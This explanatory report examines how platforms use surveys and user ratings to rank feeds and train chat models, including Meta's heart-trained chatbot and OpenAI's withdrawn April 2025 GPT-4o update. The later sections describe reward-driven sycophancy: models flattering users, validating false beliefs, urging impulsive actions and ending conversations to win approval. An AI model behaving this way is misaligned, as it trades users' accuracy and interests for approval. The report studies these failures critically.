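This narrowing may be specific to politics. Milli's team contrasts it with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference gave people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. The pool of posts was also tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. A platform can choose from thousands of posts, some of which may be civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

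The rule for breaking ties mattered a lot. Suppose a reader answers "yes" to 14 of the 20 tweets. Those 14 tie for ten places, so the ranking needs another criterion to decide which four to leave out. When the team left out hostile tweets first, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't get more content from their own side. In the example, that rule still fills all ten places with tweets the reader said yes to. A coarse survey scale produces many ties, which leaves a lot of room for a second criterion.

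A real platform would probably get weaker effects from this kind of ranking. Milli's team had each participant's own answer for every tweet, while a platform has to predict nearly all of them, and such predictions are often weak. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Nobody browsed the reordered timeline, so the audit can't show whether it would have changed how much people used Twitter.

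### Experiments since the audit

Several groups have since let people state preferences about their feed as a whole instead of item by item. A language model can then compare each new post with what the person said, which avoids some of the difficulty of generalizing from a few answers to every post.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, reordered people's own X feeds by values they had reported in a questionnaire or set with sliders. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the reordered feed from the original without labels, although this got harder as they combined more values. Their ability to recognize the reordered feed doesn't show that they liked it. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, which means that two random posts were in the same order in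 both feeds about 53% of the time.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested whether people preferred feeds built from their stated preferences to a baseline feed. People who were interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Among people who specified their preferences through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method a platform uses to ask people what they want may therefore matter as much as asking them at all.

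People may also give more weight to diversity when they think about a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 young American adults design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants considered their feeds more satisfying than one that maximized engagement, and the news sources were more reliable. They also named diversity among the values that guided them, so the narrowing in the Twitter audit may not be inevitable. But people designing a feed for somebody else, with a researcher present, may apply principles that they don't follow when scrolling their own. The researchers also excluded the few people whose behavior already matched their stated preferences.

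#### Ten days on YouTube Shorts

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a field experiment on a live video feed. It presents a browser extension that lets people write down what they want to see more of or avoid on YouTube Shorts. The extension asks about videos when the match is uncertain, and suggests new preferences when a person's behavior hints at one, such as disliking a video game clip after watching several. It then adds and removes videos automatically. It also simulates engagement with videos the person says they want, so that YouTube's own algorithm receives stated preferences as behavioral signals.

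Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some had the full system, while the others could state preferences but had to remember to do so and start each adjustment themselves:

| | Full system | Users had to take the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos the user wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

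In both groups, viewing time mostly followed what the feed offered. With the full system, the share of viewing time spent on videos people wanted was about 1.2 times those videos' share of the feed. In the other group, the two shares were almost equal. So although people in the second group spent a low share of their time on videos they wanted, this is not good evidence that they actually preferred the rest. The figures are rough because there were so few participants, and the prompts may have made people more deliberate about what they watched.

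#### Criteria that researchers choose

Larger experiments have mostly tested changes that researchers think would be good for users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, for example, or added news from reliable sources. None of the five learned from what the individual user said they wanted.

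Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations on the study's index, but an index of users' own opinions of their experiences on the platforms got worse by 0.038. The worse experiences came mainly from adding news and from posts that challenged political stereotypes, both of which Stray and colleagues suggest people may find unpleasant.

In a two-month experiment that Northwestern University (2026) describes, a feed that gave less prominence to extremely active users and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a similar experiment on X, which moved posts up or down according to their hostility rather than users' wishes.

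### Facebook tries "worth your time" and "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by predicting whether users would say in a survey that a post was worth their time. In a 15-day test on the real feed, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

The drop in false claims is a somewhat surprising side effect, because the survey question doesn't mention accuracy. Low predicted ratings and false claims seem to have coincided often enough in political posts on Facebook that ranking by the ratings also reduced false claims. Fifteen days is too short to learn whether publishers would adapt.

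Facebook also improved survey answers by using feedback that users volunteer. In 2022 it trained a model to predict dislike from light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and answers that a post led to useful political discussion by 4.3%, and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. So a platform can use surveys to check whether another signal improves the feed, even if it doesn't rank by the answers.

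The most revealing case is a question about the world instead of the user. Facebook asked people whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world," and found that posts with a wide reach were more likely to get the second answer. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report, describe what the company did next:

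1. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.
2. In early tests this reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often.
3. The team then tried moving a larger set of posts down less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall.
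4. Facebook approved the softer version.

According to an internal summary that the reporters saw, the first results were good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach." The newspaper didn't give the size of the decrease. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the newspaper had no authority to make decisions.

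Both accounts can be true. Facebook launched a model built on users' answers but accepted less improvement than the model could have delivered. In effect, the team looked for the ranking that removed the most "bad for the world" posts without reducing sessions.

### Meta asks whether people will come back

A company that won't accept a loss of sessions has a reason to look for a survey question whose answers correlate with sessions. The fullest public account of such a search is a study by Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta, which used nearly 199,000 answers to compare questions about returning, interests and time well spent.

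They began with a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day from 28 days of past activity, that day's activity, the person's reactions to the video, and some facts about both. Coming back meant watching more than a minimal number of videos. They then gave the model one survey answer and measured how often its predictions were right:

| Added to the model | All users | Users with little recorded activity |
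|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. The other two could still be useful, because whether someone opens an app tomorrow depends mostly on habit, and one worthwhile video may hardly affect it. The question about returning also has an advantage, since it asks about almost exactly what the model predicts.

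If people answer mainly from their general plans to use the app, their answers will predict whether they return but will be much the same for every video, so the answers can't help the platform choose between videos. The platform therefore needs an experiment to establish whether showing different videos would bring more people back, even if survey answers predict well who returns.

For the experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate p, the chance that a given person would call themselves likely to return after a given video. They then adjusted the existing ranking score:

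- If p was above 0.76, the video got a fixed boost.
- If p was below 0.38, the score fell by an amount proportional to 0.38 − p.
- In between, the score stayed the same.

The upper limit was set so that about 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, and the lower limit so that about 60% of demoted videos would deserve the demotion. Up to 40% of demotions would therefore be mistakes, but the penalty is small for videos just below the lower limit.

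An A/B test ran for 14 days and found these changes:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.17% | ±0.10 |
| Skip rate | −0.19% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The study labels these figures as both percentages and percentage points, but percentages seem more likely because sessions per user is a count. With a gain of 0.03%, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it only about one extra time a year. The low end of the margin of error is also close to zero.

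The effect on unwanted content was around fifty times as large, far too big to be chance. Meta designed the question to predict retention, but ranking by the answers did little for retention and noticeably reduced complaints. This suggests that the answers contain information about the videos and not only about people's habits. For users, fewer unwanted videos may well be the more valuable result.

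Two weeks of data can't support strong claims about lasting benefit. In the October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues wrote of "long-term user satisfaction." In the published abstract, they refer more modestly to whether a recommendation supports a future return, and they now state that their results don't establish longer-run value for users. The results table lists only statistically significant changes, and none of its measures is a survey answer, so we can't tell from it whether people found the videos more worthwhile.

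### Do users and companies gain together?

On an optimistic reading, surveys serve companies' own interests because the answers capture some of what makes people come back that engagement signals miss. Meta's test fits this reading, as do the live tests of survey models at Kuaishou and on Facebook Reels, where satisfaction and usage rose together. Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

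Independent experiments give some support to the idea that feeds can be improved without reducing usage. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X, whose own ranking evidently did not maximize usage.

A more skeptical reading starts from who chooses the questions. The same platforms said that not every survey model correlated with retention, and that it depended on the wording and on how they defined retention. A company can try many questions, keep those that go along with usage, and publish the results. Here is an invented example with four survey models, all of which improve what users report:

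| Survey model | Users' reported experience | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0% | +0.10% |
| B | +0.5% | +0.05% |
| C | +2.0% | −0.20% |
| D | +1.5% | −0.05% |

A company that refuses to lose sessions launches only models A and B. Anyone who sees only those two will conclude that what is good for users is also good for business, although sessions fall slightly on average across all four models. Users also miss out on the other two models, which would have helped them most. Facebook's stronger "bad for the world" model looks like an example of model C.

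Chance makes this selection worse. If a company tests 20 models that have no effect on sessions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant increase. Meta's gain in sessions was close enough to zero that it could easily have arisen this way, but its drop in reported content was too large for that to be likely.

Short tests may also lead companies to reject changes that would have brought benefits later, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did. Some models like C or D might therefore move to the other group if the company ran the test for long enough.

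I think the two readings are compatible. The published tests are good evidence that some survey signals help users without reducing usage, but poor evidence of how common such signals are, because nobody outside the companies knows how many were tried and dropped. Meta uses the interest question for Reels even though it added nothing significant in the retention study, which suggests that companies don't select only on next-day return. But the Reels test also reported higher engagement, so this doesn't show that Meta would keep a question that lowered engagement.

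Experiments run outside the companies avoid this filter, and their results are more mixed. For instance, when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. A company that made that change for everyone would probably lose money, at least at first.

### Why well-being barely moves

Ranking changes that clearly alter the feed usually have no visible effect on surveys about people's lives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. General satisfaction with the platform is also hard to move. One Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

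Finding no effect is informative only if the test could have detected one. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for a difference of 0.01. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after the change to "meaningful social interactions." If the groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. This is fairly strong evidence that people with and without the new ranking had about the same well-being on average.

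The experiment provides much less evidence about whether Facebook affects well-being. Both groups used Facebook and saw posts from the same publishers, so comparing them can't detect harm or benefit that reaches everyone.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a change lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for one user in twenty and does nothing to the rest, the average falls by only 0.01, which almost no experiment will detect. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. To measure the effect on such users, a company has to identify them and survey them separately.

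Many experiments also change only a small part of people's media use. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being after six months, but their extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

Questions about specific experiences give clearer answers than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative comparison with others fell by 2%, which has some value even though general well-being didn't change. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise general well-being.

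Changing a feed sometimes does have an effect, and it can be the opposite of what was expected. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health, raising an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. Increased loneliness may be part of the reason. The study followed only 664 desktop users for six weeks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that a less hostile feed isn't necessarily better for the person reading it.

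Null results from one platform may not hold on another. Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no detectable effect on political attitudes. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that turning on the ranking for X users in 2023 made their political opinions more conservative within seven weeks.

Satisfaction can even rise when the posts stay the same. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter for toxic political content. Participants offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have counted the filter as a success. But those who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it.

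Workshop participants suggested testing larger changes to the ranking and asking people about their last session. A question about a session covers the combined effect of many videos, which a question about one video misses. The last session is also recent enough that work, family and health don't obscure the effect of the feed.

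## Who rates chat replies, and how do ratings become training data?

Companies that build chat models have traditionally paid annotators to compare replies using written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta uses such comparisons for its Meta AI chatbot, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. But they argue that annotators' judgments may not match everyday users' priorities. Meta has also trained models on ratings from users.

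### What companies ask users, and what they keep

ChatGPT and Claude let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user sees one reply and judges it by whatever standard they like. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when someone rates a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if that person has opted out of training. Anthropic doesn't normally train on business customers' chats, but its *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for chats they rate. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. These rules give people a good reason not to rate confidential conversations, which are therefore probably underrepresented among rated chats.

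OpenAI also sometimes shows ChatGPT users two replies side by side and asks which is better, according to *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features. This resembles an item survey because OpenAI decides when to ask. It also produces the pairs that preference training normally needs, judged by someone who knows why they wrote the prompt, but the user has to read two replies.

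Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks people to rate a whole session with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey records only the rating, not the conversation. Claude Code may then ask separately for permission to upload the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. Anthropic says it can't train its models on the answers or these transcripts. It can still use the ratings to track whether people are satisfied.

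People also rate models on public voting sites, the best known of which is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena says its voters include AI enthusiasts, students, developers, and everyday users. They choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of people who use chat models.

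Arena ranks models by using the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model a single score, rather than scoring each reply. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, for example, A's score is higher by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. With that many votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, too wide to separate models of similar quality. Arena also reweights the votes to correct for showing some models more often than others, but this doesn't correct for who chooses to vote.

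The votes can influence training as well as rankings. Arena lets developers test several versions of an unreleased model under code names, and shares conversation data with them to help improve it. An earlier policy let LMArena give them samples of up to 20% of the votes. The company has said that votes already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in making that claim because it sells evaluations to AI companies. But a developer that picks the version with the most votes is optimizing for voters' preferences, whether or not it trains on the votes directly.

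### Few people rate, and they aren't typical

About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a "love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding down on a message. In *Reading Between the Lines*, developers using Google's internal coding assistant gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns. That is roughly one rating for every two developers in nine weeks, even though the sample included only people who had made more than ten requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Google counted both thumbs and Meta counted only hearts.

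Rated messages also differ from unrated ones. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. People often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. A model trained on hearts therefore probably learns much less about practical tasks, such as writing spreadsheet formulas, than about friendly goodbyes.

*Constraining Participation* surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons. The researchers recruited partly by asking whether people had given feedback, so this figure can't be taken as the share of all users. Comparisons within the sample are more useful, though the associations were weak. Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs buttons, and people with previous experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments. Of the 78 people who hadn't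 given feedback in the interface, about a third said they didn't know they could.

The survey found a link between people's region and whether they wrote comments, but few other demographic differences in the kinds of feedback they gave. People in different countries may still want different replies, since two groups can use the feedback buttons equally often but disagree about what deserves a thumbs-up. The sample also can't represent today's users well. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and over half lived in continental Europe, and ChatGPT's audience has grown and changed a great deal since the survey.

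The mix of ratings can change even if nobody's preferences do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions, points out that better models may get fewer complaints about basic mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 ratings concern failed tasks and 40 concern personal advice. If the number of ratings for failed tasks falls by half, personal advice rises from 40% to 57% of the total. A company that trains on all the ratings then gives personal advice more influence without having decided to.

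### Training a model to predict approval

A single thumbs-up is harder to learn from than a comparison. When an annotator prefers reply A to reply B, the prompt is the same for both, so the preference must come from a difference between the replies. A user who gives one reply a thumbs-up could be responding to the reply, the topic, or an earlier part of the conversation, or could be in a good mood.

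One solution is to train a classifier that predicts approval, and then use it as a reward model. Meta did this with hearts, in four steps:

1. It collected a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes around 100 million messages to get that many.
2. It trained a language model to read up to ten turns of the conversation and estimate p, the chance that the reply would get a heart. The loss is −log(p) if the reply got one and −log(1 − p) if it didn't. For an estimate of 0.2, that gives 1.61 or 0.22.
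3. The chat model wrote four replies to each prompt. Training then moved the model toward the reply with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
4. Meta trained on the annotators' helpfulness and safety scores at the same time, using separate prompts for each goal.

The classifier's estimates are far too high because 10% of the training examples had hearts, compared with 0.1% of real messages. If Meta sampled the other replies at random, an estimate of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This doesn't affect the choice among four replies, because their order stays the same. Meta can also use replies without hearts as negative examples, even though most of those users probably had no complaint, because the classifier only has to learn which replies get hearts more often.

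The lack of a second reply matters more. Han and colleagues measured its effect on a public dataset of annotators' comparisons by keeping one reply from each pair and labeling it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on pairs. But the test was easier than the real problem because the team chose at random which reply to keep, so a prompt's topic gave little clue to the reply's label. With real hearts, a classifier can do well partly by recognizing emotional conversations, which doesn't help it choose between two replies to the same message.

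A better test gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions of the chat model. The classifier's average scores for the versions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in A/B tests. Since the prompts were identical, the differences in scores must reflect differences in the replies.

Meta then trained three models with different weights on the heart score, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users:

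| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain because the significance test treats prompts as independent, even though one user may have sent several.

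Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but a percentage of a reward means little when the reward's zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry formula is more useful because it converts a gap in scores into a preference rate. If Meta didn't rescale the scores, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the heavily trained model's reply to the original model's about 44% of the time, instead of 50%. That loss is noticeable, but smaller than readers may infer from "16%".

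The extra goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users had given hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, so the model learned to end conversations. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved a more serious failure of this general kind.

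Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. But people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would improve retention.

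### Learning from single ratings without a reward model

Another method trains the chat model directly on the rated replies. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

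KTO first measures how much training has changed the probability of a rated reply:

r = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

It then compares r with a reference point z, the average value of r across the replies that the new model would write to such prompts. This average is the same divergence that the penalty in RLHF uses. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the losses are:

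thumbs-up loss = w_up · (1 − σ(β · (r − z)))

thumbs-down loss = w_down · (1 − σ(β · (z − r)))

The weights w_up and w_down set how much each kind of rating counts, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. Here are three replies with both weights at 1, β at 0.1 and z at 2:

| How training changed the reply's probability | r | Loss after a thumbs-up | Loss after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
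| Raised it well above the reference point | 12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Raised it by the average amount | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowered it | −8 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In a reply of 300 word fragments, an r of 12 means each fragment is only about 4% more likely. The middle row shows the effect of the reference point, z. If the model raises the probability of a liked reply no more than that of its replies in general, it gains nothing, so it has to learn what sets the liked reply apart. Calculating z exactly would require generating many new replies, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same training batch and averaging r over these mismatched pairs, using zero if the average is negative.

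In KTO, ratings that strongly contradict the model also have little effect. A liked reply with an r of −48 gets only about 1/38 of the push it would at the reference point. This is useful if someone pressed the wrong button, but the model may also fail to learn from a correct rating that contradicts it.

Users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the weights can correct for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, a developer could set w_up to 1 and w_down between 6 and 9. For a goal such as avoiding toxic replies, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, these weights don't correct for who chose to rate.

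In experiments with models of one to 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well as DPO or better. In one test, KTO used only one reply per prompt, which reduced the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred that model's replies to reference replies 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. Researchers have continued to build on KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, applies it to models that don't write strictly one word after another.

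These experiments used research datasets, though, mostly comparisons that the team split into single labels. They don't show how well KTO works on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a real product, where only some people rate and certain topics attract more approval. Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests in real settings. They also warn that when people disagree about a reply, KTO with equal weights favors the majority. If the people who rate differ from other users, that majority may not reflect what most users prefer.

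### What paid raters and users each know

Whether a user or a paid annotator can better rate a reply depends on the request. Someone who asks for help with an apology to their sister knows whether she would find the draft stiff, while an annotator can judge only whether it is well written. If the same person asks whether two medicines are safe together, the annotator can rate the answer better because they can look it up. The user probably asked because they didn't know, and may give a thumbs-up to a clear, reassuring answer that is wrong.

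Han and colleagues at Meta read replies that users had marked with hearts and found factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. But the classifier trained on hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the team considered it useful mainly for tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on annotators' safety scores to counteract the problem, which works only if the annotators actually check.

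*Who's in Charge?* suggests that users' ratings reflect harm once users have noticed it. The team used a language model to flag conversations in which Claude might be distorting a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a theory that strangers were stalking them, or replacing the user's judgment with its own. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including in the rare cases where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments in ways they often regretted, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted.

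Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who badly wants to be told they are right might well have given it a thumbs-down. Still, it would be risky to assume that users will report a false answer when they have no reason to doubt it.

A company can combine the two groups' judgments without just adding up their scores. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness model, trained on annotators' choices, also gives the reply a high score. A warm goodbye would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a user's greeting.

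## What happened when ChatGPT learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

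A milder example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

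### What OpenAI changed in the training

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some measure whether a reply is correct or safe, for example, and others whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model uses memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and added more recent training data, among other changes.

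Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose the model can answer a question with a candid reply or a flattering one, and the starting model flatters 20% of the time. The primary reward scores the candid reply one point higher. Three changes each favor the flattering reply a little, by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 points. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(flattering reply's lead ÷ β). With β at 0.25, this gives:

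| Changes included | Candid reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| First only | 0.5 | 3% |
| Second or third only | 0.7 | 1.5% |
| All three | −0.1 | 27% |

A team that tested each change separately would see flattery in at most 3% of replies. With all three changes together, the model flatters more often than it did before training. The real weights aren't public, and the memory and data changes may have affected the model other than through the reward.

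### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and safety tests. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on misuse by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

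OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. In such tests, it looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new model. But flattery could improve all three measures, and thumbs ratings were also one of the training signals. The test could therefore show that training had increased approval, but not whether that approval was warranted.

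Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety tests, and gave those to some users. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The size of that effect isn't public. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

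Expert testers also spend time talking with each new model in what staff call a "vibe check." Some said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The newspaper's account suggests a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became a formal objection.

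The testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call." The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Late on April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

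Users liked HH in the A/B test but then complained loudly about it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither their article nor OpenAI gives figures on what the typical user thought. Most people may still have preferred the new replies when they read them, consistent with the test result. People may also enjoy one compliment but tire of repeated ones, which a rating of a single reply can't capture.

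### How sure is OpenAI about the cause?

OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer post of May 2, a week after the launch, is more specific but also more careful. It presents some claims as facts and others as guesses:

| Claim | OpenAI's level of confidence |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
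| Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model | Stated as fact |
| Each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy | "Early assessment" |
| Together, the changes weakened the primary reward | Belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, reporting that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and identified "the culprit" as training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. This probably reflects what employees concluded, but the article doesn't describe the evidence. The most direct test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models. OpenAI doesn't report such a test in either post.

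It also isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same title, Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for years. But OpenAI says in its first post that it generally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models. It may have used them before in another form or with less weight.

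The thumbs reward is a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much it contributed. Other research gives better evidence on whether training for approval changes a model and whether people approve of responses that agree with them.

### Meta changes only the weight on approval

Meta's experiment with hearts isolates the effect of approval much better than the ChatGPT case, because its three versions of the chatbot differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. Increasing that weight earned the chatbot more hearts, but also made its replies less helpful and led it to say goodbye frequently.

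Han and colleagues also found that the versions trained for hearts sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their replies were about as long as before. The number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Scores on the safety reward fell at both the lower and the higher weight.

The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions, even at the lower weight. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The original model offered sympathy and asked what was on the user's mind. The reward model gave a higher score to a reply with similar sympathy that replaced the question with reassurance and a list of resources. People often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so asking a question that kept the conversation going made a reply look less likely to get a heart.

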